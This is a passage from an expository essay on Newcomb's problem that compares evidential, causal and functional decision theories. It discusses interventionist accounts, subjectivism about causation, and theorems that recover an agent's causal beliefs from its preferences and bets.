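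These two agents agree about every probability and every causal arrow, and both are certain that they are intervening. They differ only in whether they treat their own choice as evidence about which hypothesis is true. In Lewis's terms, one agent weights the hypotheses by P(K | A) and the other by P(K), which is the original difference between EDT and CDT. So their rules still differ after they have settled every question about intervention. In the thesis, Stern first responded by giving up conditional expected utility and returning to unconditional weights.

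### Restricting the chances of a choice

Stern has since called that conclusion somewhat hasty. In *The Chances of Choices* he argues that Meek and Glymour's idea can be kept if we are stricter about what counts as a choice. The problem in Schwarz's example arises because H1 and H2 assign different chances to the agent's smoking. If both put the chance at 0.5, an intervention to smoke would not support either hypothesis over the other, and the agent's credence in O would stay at 0.5. Stern proves more generally that if every hypothesis assigns the same chance to a choice, and the choice is independent of some event under each hypothesis, then the choice and the event are also independent in the agent's credences.

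He therefore considers a principle he calls chance transparency, according to which a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of its own chance of choosing each option. Some philosophers hold that people know what they are about to do without observing themselves, which gives the principle some support. By this standard, the agent in Schwarz's example isn't making a genuine choice.

Transparency doesn't help when an agent has foreknowledge. Stern imagines a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause this, and so can a genetic condition that is much worse for the baby. Suppose, to simplify, that the condition has a probability of 0.1 and that a baby is underweight exactly when it has the condition or its mother smokes. If the woman abstains, only the condition can explain the low weight, so its probability is 1. If she smokes, its probability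 stays at 0.1. Intervening to smoke is therefore very good news, although it doesn't change the baby's genes, and conditional expected utility favors smoking even if she dislikes it.

To address this, Stern considers a stronger principle, chance indifference, which requires every option to have the same chance. If the woman's chance of smoking is 0.5 beforehand, the oracle's news raises it to about 0.91, and her choice is no longer genuine. She can keep it genuine by treating the low weight as the result of something other than her choice. Smoking is then no longer good news about the baby's genes, so she abstains.

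In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, a short summary for general readers published in 2026, Stern admits that people often come to a decision already inclined one way by their upbringing, genes or personality. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor succeeds because players have such inclinations. Stern accepts that a player has no reason to think she is intervening, which is a serious problem for two-boxers. But he says they can reply that standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, so a player can ignore the possibility that she isn't making one, however probable it is.

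This reply may defend the two-boxer, but it doesn't show that the two rules differ only in beliefs about choice. Two players could both be 99% sure that they aren't intervening, and both trust a predictor with r = 0.99. One weighs both possibilities, gets a D of about 0.97 and takes one box. The other sets the 99% aside, calculates as if she were certain to be intervening, and takes both boxes. They have the same beliefs about their choice but disagree about which possibilities should count, so they have different decision rules, meaning different ways of turning beliefs into a choice. Stern describes the remaining dispute as one about what genuine choice requires.

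### Whether there is an intervention to condition on

Schwarz has two further objections to Meek and Glymour, both about the technical meaning of "intervention". He imagines a player whose disposition completely determines what she takes, and a predictor that still makes mistakes because it sees only imperfect signs of that disposition. Her choice has no outside cause, so she has no intervention to condition on. She lacks free will in the strong sense that requires independence from prior causes. But Schwarz points out that almost nobody thinks robots have free will in that sense, and robots still face decisions.

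Even where an outside cause exists, it may be the wrong one to condition on. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in a player's muscles sometimes move her hand toward one box or both. These fluctuations are independent of her disposition, so they count as interventions. But she has no control over them, and they don't respond to what she wants or believes. If she conditioned on an intervention, she would be asking what to expect if a random twitch moved her hand, rather than what to expect if she made the choice herself.

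Schwarz first thought that causal decision theorists could avoid this by using causal models as Lewis's dependency hypotheses. The opaque box would be full with probability 1 in one model and empty with probability 1 in the other. The player could then condition on her ordinary act within each model and would still take both boxes.

In a later post, *IDT again*, Schwarz largely withdrew the suggestion after a conversation with Stern. If the box is certain to be full whatever the forecast, the forecast has no effect on the box, and the usual axioms for causal models rule out an arrow from one to the other. A player who knows the predictor's success rate therefore seems to be left with a single model, in which the contents are still uncertain. She expects the predictor to have foreseen whatever she decides, so within that model her decision is evidence of whether the box is full. Schwarz concludes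 that even Stern's interventionist theory may recommend acting on a mere correlation in Newcomb's problem.

This counts against using standard causal models to state the hypotheses. It doesn't affect Lewis's formula, because his hypotheses need only specify how the contents depend on the choice.

### Two agents with the same beliefs

Lewis's formula also leaves out interventions. If the player whose disposition determines her choice knows this about herself, her i is 0. She trusts the predictor and is certain that her choice can't affect the contents. With these beliefs, she takes both boxes if she follows CDT but only one if she follows EDT. On Meek and Glymour's account, a player with an i of 0 who trusts the predictor should always take one box.

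In Newcomb's problem, a causal and an evidential agent can agree that a box is 99% likely to be full if the player takes only that box. After watching a stranger choose, they would offer the same odds on what was in the stranger's box. They can also agree that no player's choice affects what is in the box. So on Lewis's view, two agents can share all their beliefs and still choose differently.

Joyce explains the difference between the rules by distinguishing two kinds of supposition. An agent can suppose that it is in fact taking one box and adjust its other beliefs to fit, or it can ask what would happen if it were to take one box. Any agent can do both, starting from the same credences, and its decision rule determines which result it acts on. According to Schwarz, Joyce later suggested that conditioning on an intervention might amount to asking what would happen. The two give the same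 credences when the agent is certain of the chances, but they differ in the smoking example, where the agent's credence in O is 0.82 if it conditions on intervening to smoke and 0.5 if it asks what would happen if it were to smoke.

Meek and Glymour may themselves have needed the second kind of supposition. Stern explains that they treat "no intervention" as what actually happens and interventions as hypothetical. This suggests that interventions have probability 0, in which case ordinary conditional probabilities given an intervention are undefined. An agent would instead have to consider what would be likely if it intervened, so it would no longer be following EDT.

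### The same graph with different questions

In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), Hitchcock agrees with Meek and Glymour that interventions are the right way to understand CDT, and he extends the approach to stranger problems involving crystal balls and time travelers. He argues more broadly, and Stern agrees, that anyone discussing a decision problem should use a causal model to make explicit both the causal structure they assume and the question they are asking. This separates an agent's causal assumptions from what it does with them, so two people can agree on a graph and ask different questions about it.

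MacDermott and colleagues develop this kind of comparison using mechanised causal graphs, which pair each ordinary variable with a second variable that determines how the first behaves. For the agent's choice, the second variable is the agent's policy, meaning what it would do given each possible observation. In Newcomb's problem, the policy replaces the disposition in the graph.

An evidential agent conditions on its choice, and a causal agent intervenes on it. An agent that follows functional decision theory intervenes on its policy, which the prediction depends on. A decision rule therefore has to specify both which variable to treat as chosen and whether to condition or intervene on it. Evidential and causal decision theory differ only in whether they condition or intervene.

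The classification yields six rules. An "updateful" agent evaluates its choice given what it has observed, while an "updateless" one evaluates its whole policy and ignores its observations. MacDermott and colleagues apply the rules to Newcomb's problem and two variants. In the transparent version, the player can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects her to take just that box when she sees it full. In the twin version, the player plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent with identical source code.

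| Rule | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one | both | cooperate |
| CDT | both | both | defect |
| Updateful functional | one | both | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one | one | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one | one | defect |
| Functional decision theory | one | one | cooperate |

Updateless CDT recommends one box in Newcomb's problem because the policy comes before the forecast, which is much the same reason that Spohn recommends it. The six rules produce only four patterns of choice, so even an observer who saw an agent face all three problems couldn't always tell which rule it was following.

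Some of these differences are closer to differences in belief than others. In the twin problem, a causal agent thinks of an intervention on its policy as changing how its own copy of the code compiles, which leaves its twin unaffected. A functional agent thinks of it as changing how the code compiles everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues draw a different graph for each, so these two agents disagree about what depends on what. An evidential and a causal agent, however, can use the same graph with the same probabilities.

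Meek and Glymour's reduction therefore only partly succeeds. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, an agent that uses the EDT formula and believes its choice is an intervention will choose as a causal agent does. But a causal agent doesn't need that belief, and an agent that has it may still depart from CDT when it is unsure of the chances.

If an agent trusts the predictor, accepts that the disposition the predictor read also determines its choice, and still takes both boxes for an extra $1,000, then it isn't simply maximizing conditional expected utility. It might be following Lewis's rule or setting aside the possibility that its choice isn't genuine. If the agent is instead nearly certain that it is intervening, taking both boxes fits both EDT and CDT, and an observer would need a case like Schwarz's, with uncertain chances, to tell the two apart.

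## The view that causal beliefs are themselves fixed by choices

Meek and Glymour assumed, as most writers on Newcomb's problem do, that an agent first has beliefs about what causes what and then chooses based on them. Price and Liu question that order. In their terms, an objectivist about causation holds that doing A to get B is rational because A causes B, while a subjectivist holds that A counts as a cause of B because doing A to get B is rational.

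Philosophers usually read CDT in the objectivist way, as advice on how to act on beliefs about causal relations. If subjectivism is right, one can also read it as an account of what causal beliefs are. An observer then can't measure an agent's causal dependence, D_C, before asking which rule the agent follows, because the agent's dispositions to choose partly determine its D_C.

Subjectivism has some independent support. Fernandes points out in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation* that fundamental physics makes no clear use of causal notions and its laws work in both directions of time. On this account, causal relations correspond to the evidence we need when we decide on one thing to achieve another. Hitchcock (1996) noticed in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation* that probabilistic theories of causation and of rational choice remove misleading correlations by the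 same method. He explored whether the theory of choice might come first and explain the mathematics of the theory of causation.

### An equation with too many variables

Suppose two players agree about the predictor's record but disagree about whether taking one box causes that box to be full. If both follow CDT, they choose differently. A defender of CDT has to say which player is right about the causes, and Price and Liu argue that she faces a dilemma in doing so.

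She could define causation without mentioning rational action, for example by requiring that causes come no later than their effects. Hume built time order into his definition of a cause, an approach that Price and Weslake, in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, call semantic conventionalism. On this definition, the choice can't cause the forecast, because the forecast comes first. But the definition doesn't explain why people should follow a rule about time order when those who ignore it keep finding a million dollars. Dummett's habit of saying "Click!" before opening envelopes raises the same difficulty. Price and Liu think any other criterion would have this problem too, because we could always imagine a reliable correlation that fails the criterion but still seems useful.

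Alternatively, a defender of CDT could define causes as whatever it is rational to use as means. This definition makes it obvious why causes matter to choice. But she can no longer use the causal facts to show that taking both boxes is rational, because she has to know what is rational before she can say what the causal facts are. She also needs an account of rationality that doesn't mention causes, and Price and Liu presume that only defenders of EDT have one.

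Causal decision theory connects the causal facts to the rational choice, so anyone who knows one can work out the other. In Newcomb's problem, people dispute both, which is why proponents of this view say that the causalist has "an equation with too many variables".

A causalist might turn instead to what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. Dummett describes a case in which a psychologist has put either £10 or £1,000 in each of two boxes, depending on what he expects the player to do. Smith opens both and gets £20. He says that if he had opened only one, he would have got no more than £10. Jones replies that if Smith had opened only one, the psychologist would have put £1,000 in each. Price and Liu argue that the causalist can't just assume that Smith is right. If she favors his claim because it holds the past fixed, she again has to explain why claims that hold the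 past fixed should guide action. The dispute matters because the main versions of CDT rank acts by what would happen if the agent performed them, as Gallow shows.

### What choices reveal

Price and Liu define a "behavioural conditional credence" to compare the two rules without favouring either. We can read an ordinary credence off an agent's bets. If it will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, its credence in rain is 0.7, however it reached that figure. A behavioural conditional credence extends this idea to states that may depend on the agent's act. It measures how strongly the agent chooses as if a state depended on its act, whichever rule or belief produced the choices.

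Write B(F | one) and B(F | both) for an agent's behavioural credences that the opaque box is full, given each choice. It is indifferent between one box and two when M · B(F | one) equals T + M · B(F | both), or

B(F | one) − B(F | both) = T/M

The left side is D, and the right side is the agent's switch point. So an agent that switches at T = $490,000 has a difference of 0.49 between its two behavioural credences. (The switch point doesn't reveal the credences themselves, since 0.99 and 0.50 would give the same difference as 0.49 and 0.)

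Price and Liu then divide CDT into two parts:

CDT = CDTψ + FDT

The first part of CDT, CDTψ, is a psychological principle about how a rational agent's behavioural credences follow from its causal beliefs. The second part, FDT, connects those behavioural credences to choices. FDT here is the conditional decision theory that Peter Fishburn published in 1964, not functional decision theory. We can divide EDT the same way, with a principle EDTψ that sets the behavioural credences equal to the agent's ordinary conditional credences.

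```
causal beliefs ────── CDTψ ───┐
                              ├──> D ─── FDT ───> choice
conditional credences ─ EDTψ ─┘
```

We can therefore infer D from an agent's choices, but not the rule behind it. In these terms, two agents with different decision rules differ only in the psychological principle they follow.

An earlier version of the idea was less neutral. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) described CDT as EDT plus a principle that causal beliefs should guide an agent's credences in outcomes given acts. This assumes that the credences behind a choice are evidential. The later version leaves open where the behavioural credences come from, so a causalist can accept it without conceding anything.

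A subjectivist adds that causal beliefs are a way of recording these credences, though still useful guides in ordinary cases. Price compares them to a high-level programming language, which people use because they would make more mistakes writing machine code. But when people disagree about the causal facts, as in Newcomb's problem, the subjectivist gives priority to the credences.

### The analogy with chance

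Lewis took both boxes and treated causation as an objectivist would, but he was a subjectivist about chance. His Principal Principle says that if you know the chance of an event, your credence in it should equal that chance, unless you have unusual evidence. He thought the principle captured everything we know about chance. He also told rival theorists not to call anything "chance" until they had shown how knowing about it could constrain credence. Price and Liu ask causalists to meet the same standard for causation.

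Suppose you know that a coin is fair, but a crystal ball that you have good reason to trust shows it landing tails. Lewis would say that the chance of tails is still 0.5 but that you should expect tails, so the Principal Principle has an exception. The philosopher Ned Hall prefers to keep the principle without exceptions and say that the chance of tails isn't 0.5. Both would bet on tails. Someone who kept the chance at 0.5 and refused to allow exceptions would accept an even bet on heads. Price and Liu know of nobody who defends this position about chance, but they think two-boxers hold its counterpart about causation.

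| Position | The coin, once the ball shows tails | Causal beliefs of an agent that takes one box when r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's | Chance of tails 0.5, credence near 1 | Its choice doesn't affect the contents (D_C = 0), and it is rational to make an exception to CDT |
| Hall's | Chance and credence both near 1 | Its choice affects the contents (D_C = 0.98), so CDT recommends one box |
| The hardliner's | Chance and credence both 0.5 | Its choice doesn't affect the contents, so taking one box is irrational |

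Dummett's 1954 account of "Click!" matches Lewis's position, and his 1964 account matches Hall's. A defender of EDT need not adopt either position. In *Evidence, decision and causality*, Ahmed (2014) argues against the view that agents should choose whatever will probably cause the outcomes they want. A one-boxer who accepts his argument can keep ordinary causal beliefs without treating Newcomb's problem as an exception to a general rule.

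Price also argues that Lewis's views about chance and choice conflict. In his example, God offers you a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 for a correct bet on heads and $50 for a correct bet on tails. Satan truthfully adds that when you bet, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. Based on the chances alone, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. With Satan's information, heads is worth $1 and tails $49.50, and Lewis's treatment of crystal balls favors tails.

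If you may also decline to bet, Satan's figure is conditional on your betting, while Lewis's formula for CDT needs unconditional credences. Price argues that the formula must use 0.5 instead and recommend heads. That would be strange, since being allowed to refuse a free bet shouldn't change which side you take.

Lewis may be able to avoid this conflict. If your probability of betting is b, and the coin is equally likely to land heads or tails if you don't bet, your unconditional credence in tails is 0.5 + 0.49b. His formula favors tails when this credence is above 2/3, which means b is above about 0.34. Since the bet is free, you should be almost certain that you will take it. Price would reply that an agent has no credences about what it will do while it is still deliberating, so the conflict depends on that claim. Lewis set such cases aside as "much more problematic for decision theory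 than the Newcomb problems".

The comparison between two-boxers and the hardliner also seems unfair, because the hardliner ignores the crystal ball when forming a credence about the coin, whereas a two-boxer takes the predictor's record into account. Once she has decided to take both boxes, she is 99% sure that the opaque box is empty and would bet accordingly. She denies only that this gives her a reason to take only one box.

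In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow shows how a causalist can also use news from the future. A bet on a fair coin wins you $100 on heads and loses you $50 on tails, and an oracle tells you that the coin will land tails. A version of CDT that relied only on the chances would value the bet at $25 and recommend it, even though you know you will lose. Gallow argues that when we ask what would happen if you bet, we should hold fixed whatever doesn't depend causally on your betting, including how the coin lands. CDT then values the bet at −$50 and recommends declining. So a causalist can trust the oracle, accept that the chance of heads is 0.5, and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

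### When the question is about words

Suppose two agents both take one box until T reaches $980,000. One thinks its choice influences the contents, while the other thinks it doesn't but that ignoring the correlation would be foolish. They agree about what one-boxers and two-boxers will find, and they would make the same bets on what is in a stranger's box. Price and Liu would say that these agents disagree only about how to use the word "cause".

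If an agent's choices fix its causal beliefs, whether a one-boxer follows EDT or believes in unusual causation may be a question about words. An observer who ruled out CDT because a one-boxer's D_C was 0 would learn only that the agent uses "cause" as Dummett did in 1954, not as he did in 1964.

This conclusion doesn't extend to the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers, who differ in D. It doesn't extend to every pair of one-boxers either. An agent that suspects a hidden trapdoor expects someone watching from behind the box to see the money disappear, while an agent that trusts only the correlation doesn't. The question is purely verbal only if the agents have the same expectations about everything else.

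Joyce's definition of Newcomb's problem rules out any belief in such influence, so the question doesn't arise. Gallow, in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, treats the disagreement over definitions as partly a difference in interests. Joyce fixes the causal beliefs in advance because he wants to know which theory of rational choice is correct. Price and Liu are asking what causation is, and fixing those beliefs would rule out the answer they favor.

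### Why influence should matter

Causalists can reply when asked to explain why causes should guide action. Their basic thought, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a good decision aims to produce a good outcome and not merely evidence of one. Gallow supports this with a case in which two boxes, left and right, always hold the same amount. A predictor that you are certain is accurate has put $100 in each box if it predicted you would take the left one, and $10 in each if it predicted you would take the right.

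An evidential agent would pay up to $90 for the left box. A friend who could see that both boxes hold $100 would think this a waste, because the agent could get the same $100 from the right box for nothing. The friend would think the same if both boxes held $10. According to Gallow, people who prefer the left box confuse control over what they should believe about the boxes with control over what is in them.

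This explains the causalist's rule without defining causes by what it is rational to do. It is unlikely to persuade a subjectivist, because Gallow stipulates that the choice doesn't affect the contents, and Price and Liu reject that kind of stipulation. They could point out that people who pay $50 for the left box go home with $50, while people who take the right box for nothing go home with $10. The friend's view and the players' winnings support opposite choices, which is much the same standoff Lewis described.

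### Correlation without influence

The familiar case of a gene that promotes both smoking and cancer is more useful to causalists because it doesn't depend on disputed causal claims. People who would have smoked but abstain to lower their probability of cancer carry the gene as often as smokers do, so they get cancer just as often and miss the pleasure of smoking. We can establish this by counting cases, without first agreeing on a definition of "cause".

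Price and Liu accept the point. They imagine an evidentialist called Devi who answers causalists by asking, "Why won'cha get rich?" If the causalists can show from undisputed facts that her policy wouldn't leave her better off, she follows their advice. She therefore smokes, but she still takes one box in Newcomb's problem because both sides agree that one-boxers end up richer.

Price had proposed a different test, assigning people to the two acts at random. People assigned to abstain from smoking would carry the gene as often as people assigned to smoke, so the correlation gives no reason to abstain. If players assigned to take one box still found the million far more often than players assigned to take two, he thinks it would be rational to take only one box.

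This test's result depends on how the predictor works. Price assumes a seer who can foresee even a random assignment, but says realistic predictors would "fail dismally" at this. If the predictor reads players' dispositions, D would be 0 among randomly assigned players, and the test would favor taking both boxes. But if that predictor can also read Devi's reasons for taking one box, she will usually find the million. The two tests therefore seem to give different answers in the most ordinary version of Newcomb's problem.

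Price needs a reason for agents to treat their own choices as if someone had assigned them at random. He argues that a deliberating agent has the final say over what she does. If she could learn in advance a fact that was supposed to match her choice, she could break the match by choosing differently. So she can't treat her choice as evidence of anything she could, in principle, have known beforehand. If a correlation survives because she couldn't have known the fact beforehand, Price counts the connection as causal.

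A causalist can object that this is circular. The difference that remains in a randomized trial is D_C, so an evidentialist who counts only that difference is already using the causal agent's quantity. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce makes a related objection to ratificationism, a version of EDT on which agents should choose only what they would still endorse after deciding on it. He argues that the valid ratificationist arguments presuppose CDT. Price might welcome the causalist's objection, since he wants the two theories to coincide, but it casts doubt on his claim that the evidential theory comes first.

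### Other signs of causal belief

Causal beliefs also do work outside an agent's own choices. Price allows that causation has "other conceptual ties" which some people may prefer to keep in strange cases. An observer could look for at least three kinds of evidence:

- **Explanation.** Asked why a one-boxer's box was full, an agent that believes in influence should mention the player's choice. An agent that doesn't should mention only what the predictor detected beforehand.
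- **Experiments.** An agent that believes in influence should expect the correlation to survive if coin tosses after the forecast decide who takes one box. An agent that attributes the correlation to dispositions shouldn't.
- **Other players.** An agent that believes in influence should expect causal reasoners who share its view of the game to take one box. If it thinks only the correlation justifies one-boxing, it should expect them to take both.

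A subjectivist can reply that these signs may conflict in strange cases, and that we would then have to decide which to call causal belief. For example, an agent might explain the box's contents by the player's disposition, but still expect randomly assigned one-boxers to find the million because the agent trusts Satan's crystal ball.

Even so, the signs are facts about the agent that D leaves out. Theorems about recovering causal models from choices in other problems use the same idea. Suppose two agents take one box until T reaches $980,000, but one expects a difference of 0.98 among randomly assigned players and the other expects none. They disagree about the result of an experiment, so they don't differ only in wording. The agent that expects no difference acts on a correlation that it thinks random assignment would remove, which violates both CDT and Price's version of EDT.

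## The view that causal beliefs can be recovered from other choices

An agent that takes one box until T reaches $980,000 has a D of 0.98, but its choices of boxes don't show whether it thinks choosing affects what the boxes contain. Several economists and computer scientists have proved that an observer can work out an agent's causal beliefs from enough choices of other kinds.

These results extend the representation theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 by adding a causal model. Savage showed that if an agent's preferences between bets satisfy certain axioms, an observer can recover the agent's probabilities and utilities from those preferences.

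### Preferences between interventions

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont 2024) starts from an agent's preferences between interventions. For example, a central bank intervenes on the interest rate by setting it, and its preferences between rates depend partly on what it expects to happen to unemployment under each one. Interventions can also be conditional, as in "if the forecast was two-boxing, fill the opaque box; otherwise do nothing."

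Their causal models have two kinds of variables. Factors outside the model determine the exogenous variables, and equations determine the endogenous ones. The agent can be unsure about the exogenous variables, whose values together make up a context. It ranks each action A by

V(A) = Σ P(context) · u(outcome of A in that context)

Halpern and Piermont recover the equations from preferences by checking when the agent is indifferent to an additional intervention. A background case is a complete list of the values that all the variables would have without any intervention. If, in some background case, the agent is indifferent between setting Y to y and setting both Y to y and Z to z, then it treats setting Y to y as enough to make Z equal z.

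They state five axioms, most of them in terms of this test.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Cancellation | If two equally long lists of actions call for the same interventions, the same number of times, in every background case, the agent can't favor one list over the other when it compares them action by action |
| Model uniqueness | For each context, the agent takes only one background case seriously, so it has no doubts about the equations |
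| Definiteness | After any intervention, every other endogenous variable has at least one value that the agent would see no point in setting it to, because it treats the variable as already having that value |
| Centeredness | Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing |
| Recursivity | Influence never runs in a circle |

Cancellation serves the same purpose as Savage's axioms. It implies, for example, that an agent's preference for filling the box over leaving it alone after a forecast of two-boxing can't depend on what the agent would do after a forecast of one-boxing.

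Halpern and Piermont prove that an agent whose preferences meet all five axioms ranks actions as if it had a causal model, a probability for each context and a utility for each outcome. An observer can therefore test whether any causal model fits an agent's preferences before asking which one does.

### Asking whether the choice fills the box

In Newcomb's problem, let the exogenous variables be the player's disposition and whether the predictor slips, which it does 1% of the time. The endogenous variables are the choice, the forecast and the contents of the opaque box. The choice follows the disposition, and the box is full if the forecast was one-boxing. An agent that thinks the choice doesn't influence the forecast believes the forecast matches the player's disposition unless the predictor slips. An agent that thinks the choice does influence the forecast believes the forecast matches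 the choice unless the predictor slips. If nobody intervenes, both models give the same results, so nobody could tell them apart from records of past games.

Take the background case in which the player is a two-boxer and the predictor doesn't slip. Without an intervention, the player takes both boxes and the opaque box is empty. The observer asks the agent to compare two actions, each of which does nothing in any other case:

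- In this case, set the choice to one box.
- In this case, set the choice to one box and also fill the opaque box.

An agent that believes in influence expects the box to be full either way, so it is indifferent. An agent that doesn't believe in influence expects the player to end up with one empty box unless somebody fills it, so it strictly prefers the action that fills the box.

The answer depends on the background case.

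| Player's disposition | Does the predictor slip? | Box before the intervention | Agent that sees no influence | Agent that believes in influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-boxing | No | Empty | Prefers to fill it | Indifferent |
| Two-boxing | Yes | Full | Indifferent | Prefers to fill it |
| One-boxing | No | Full | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| One-boxing | Yes | Empty | Prefers to fill it | Prefers to fill it |

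If the player is a one-boxer, setting the choice to one box changes nothing, so the comparison provides no evidence about influence. If the player is a two-boxer and the predictor errs, the usual pattern reverses. The agent that believes in influence thinks that making the player take one box would lead the predictor to forecast two-boxing by mistake and leave the box empty.

If the observer didn't specify a background case, neither agent would be indifferent. Suppose half of all players are two-boxers. Once the choice is set to one box, the agent that believes in influence sees a 1% chance that the box is empty, so it would pay up to $10,000 to have the box filled as well. The agent that sees no influence puts that chance at 50%, so it would pay up to $500,000.

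Indifference can also mean that the agent gives the background case no credence. An agent that is certain it is a one-boxer won't care what happens in a case where it is a two-boxer. The observer can check for this by asking the agent to compare filling the box with emptying it in the same case. If it is indifferent about that too, the observer can't infer anything about its causal beliefs from the original answer.

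### When only one causal model fits

The indifference test can also mislead if the agent doesn't care about a variable. Suppose an agent thinks a hidden trapdoor empties the box whenever the player takes both, and that the forecast plays no part. If the agent cares only about money, it doesn't care what the forecast was. The observer can learn that the agent thinks its choice affects the contents, but not whether it thinks its choice also affects the forecast, because the agent would have the same preferences either way.

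Halpern and Piermont rule this out with an axiom they call strong definiteness. After any intervention, exactly one value of each remaining endogenous variable must pass the indifference test. This must hold in every background case to which the agent gives some credence.

Given the other axioms, strong definiteness holds exactly when the agent's preferences identify its causal model. If only one value passes, every model that fits the preferences gives the variable that value, so the models agree about the effects of every intervention. If two values pass, the agent is indifferent between them, and an observer could write a model with either. In the trapdoor example, the observer could remove this ambiguity by paying the agent an extra cent whenever the forecast is one-boxing, because the agent would then care about all three endogenous variables.

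Even with strong definiteness, the preferences don't fix the probabilities. Utility in these models may depend on the context, so making a context twice as probable and everything in it half as important wouldn't change any preference. Assuming that the agent values a dollar equally in every context rules this out.

Model uniqueness is a more awkward assumption for Newcomb's problem, because a causal agent may think there is only a 50% chance that its choice influences the forecast, and so be unsure about the equations. The observer can handle this by adding an exogenous variable for whether the influence exists, which turns doubt about an equation into doubt about the context. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, instead let the agent assign probabilities to several causal models and average each intervention's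 expected utility across them.

### Bets after an intervention

Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, recovers a causal graph from an agent's bets. The agent first picks a policy that sets some variables to particular values, then bets on the others.

Schenone's example is a bet that a Mr. Kane will earn more than $100,000 a year. If you observe that Mr. Kane chose to go to college and earned a degree, you learn something about his ability as well as his education. If you force him to get the degree, you learn nothing about his ability, so you might bet on high earnings after the observation but not after the intervention.

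An agent could bet on the opaque box in the same way. Suppose it believes the predictor is 99% accurate and half of all players are one-boxers. After watching a player freely take one box, it should accept odds of up to 99 to 1 on the box being full. After forcing a player to take one box, it should still accept up to 99 to 1 if it believes the choice influences the box's contents, but only even odds otherwise.

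Schenone counts one variable as a cause of a second if forcing the first to a different value, while holding all the remaining variables fixed, changes the agent's bets on the second. This definition picks out direct causes, so an agent that thinks its choice affects the box's contents through the forecast would treat the choice as a cause of the forecast and the forecast as a cause of the contents. The observer has to let the forecast vary to see the choice's indirect effect on the contents.

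Three axioms link this definition to the agent's probabilities:

- Causes don't run in circles.
- Each direct cause of a variable carries information about it that the other causes don't.
- If neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent once the agent knows the causes of both.

Schenone proves that if an agent bets by expected utility, these axioms hold exactly when a causal graph represents its beliefs, and that the graph is unique. With a fourth axiom, an observer can calculate the agent's beliefs after an intervention from its ordinary beliefs about correlations. The fourth axiom is roughly that once the agent knows the values of all of a variable's causes, it doesn't matter whether those values arose naturally or somebody set them.

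The theorem also assumes that the agent has included every variable that might explain a correlation, and that it gives every combination of values a nonzero probability. Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because the predictor never fills the box after forecasting two-boxing. To apply the theorem, the observer would have to allow a small chance that the predictor fills the box by mistake.

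Schenone's approach requires few assumptions about how the agent chooses between boxes. A side bet on the contents doesn't affect them, and the agent has no reason to treat its willingness to bet as evidence about them, so EDT and CDT value the bet the same way. An observer could therefore use such bets to find that an agent believes its choice of boxes has no influence on the contents, without first deciding whether the agent follows EDT or CDT.

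### Treating the agent's own acts as interventions

Other methods infer causal beliefs from the agent's free choices. In *Subjective Causality in Choice*, Ellis and Thysen (2022) consider an agent that sees data on past actions and their results, then picks an action. The observer changes the data and watches how the agent's choices change.

Their main example is a doctor who chooses between two treatments for Alzheimer's disease. She cares only about her patients' health, but her data also include two signs of the disease in the brain, plaques and tangles.

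| | Share of patients who are healthy |
|---|---|
| Neither plaques nor tangles | 60% |
| Plaques only | 70% |
| Tangles only | 20% |
| Both | 30% |

Nearly all patients who got treatment A have no plaques, and nearly all who got treatment B have them. A quarter of the patients who got A have tangles, compared with three quarters of those who got B.

If the doctor thinks the treatments affect tangles, she expects 50% of patients to be healthy on A and 40% on B, so she prescribes A. If she thinks instead that tangles influenced which treatment past patients got, she assumes half her patients will have tangles whatever she prescribes. She then expects 40% to be healthy on A and 50% on B, so she prescribes B.

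Ellis and Thysen show that an observer can learn a good deal about the doctor's causal graph by varying the data. For example, if she is indifferent between the treatments whenever plaques are unrelated to everything else in the data, then every causal chain she sees from treatment to health must pass through plaques. With a finite number of well-chosen datasets, the observer can find the shortest such chains and the variables she regards as confounders, which are those that affected both the past choice of treatment and something else that matters to health. Graphs that agree on these, and on the shortest chains from each confounder to health, lead to the same choices, so the observer can't distinguish them.

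But Ellis and Thysen assume that the doctor predicts the result of each treatment by intervening on it in her graph. An evidential doctor who considered her own choices typical of those in the data wouldn't need a graph. She would see that 50% of the patients who got A were healthy, compared with 40% of those who got B, and prescribe A. An observer who used Ellis and Thysen's method would wrongly conclude that she thought nothing had confounded the past choice of treatment.

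The same confusion arises with every dataset, because an evidential agent that goes by the rates in the data chooses exactly like a causal agent whose graph has a single arrow from action to outcome. If both saw a record of past Newcomb players, both would take one box, and someone using the method would infer that both believe the choice causes the box to be filled.

Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, face the same difficulty with the Prisoner's Dilemma. They model a player who chooses as if there were a probability α that her opponent will do whatever she does. Otherwise, the opponent's choice is independent of hers and is to defect with probability P. Scale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 more than mutual defection. Let x be the gain from defecting against a cooperator and y the gain from defecting against a defector. She cooperates when

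α > (1 − α)[P · y + (1 − P) · x]

If x and y are equal, this condition reduces to α > x/(1 + x). Defecting then adds x to the agent's payoff whatever the opponent does, and the opponent's cooperation adds 1 + x, so the condition is again the test D > T/M, with α as D, x as T and 1 + x as M.

Daley and Sadowski identify α from a player's choices in many such games. Suppose a player is indifferent in every game where x + y = 0.5. She gives the two gains equal weight, so P must be 0.5 in those games. The right side of the inequality is then (1 − α) × 0.25. Because she is indifferent, this must equal α, so α is 0.2.

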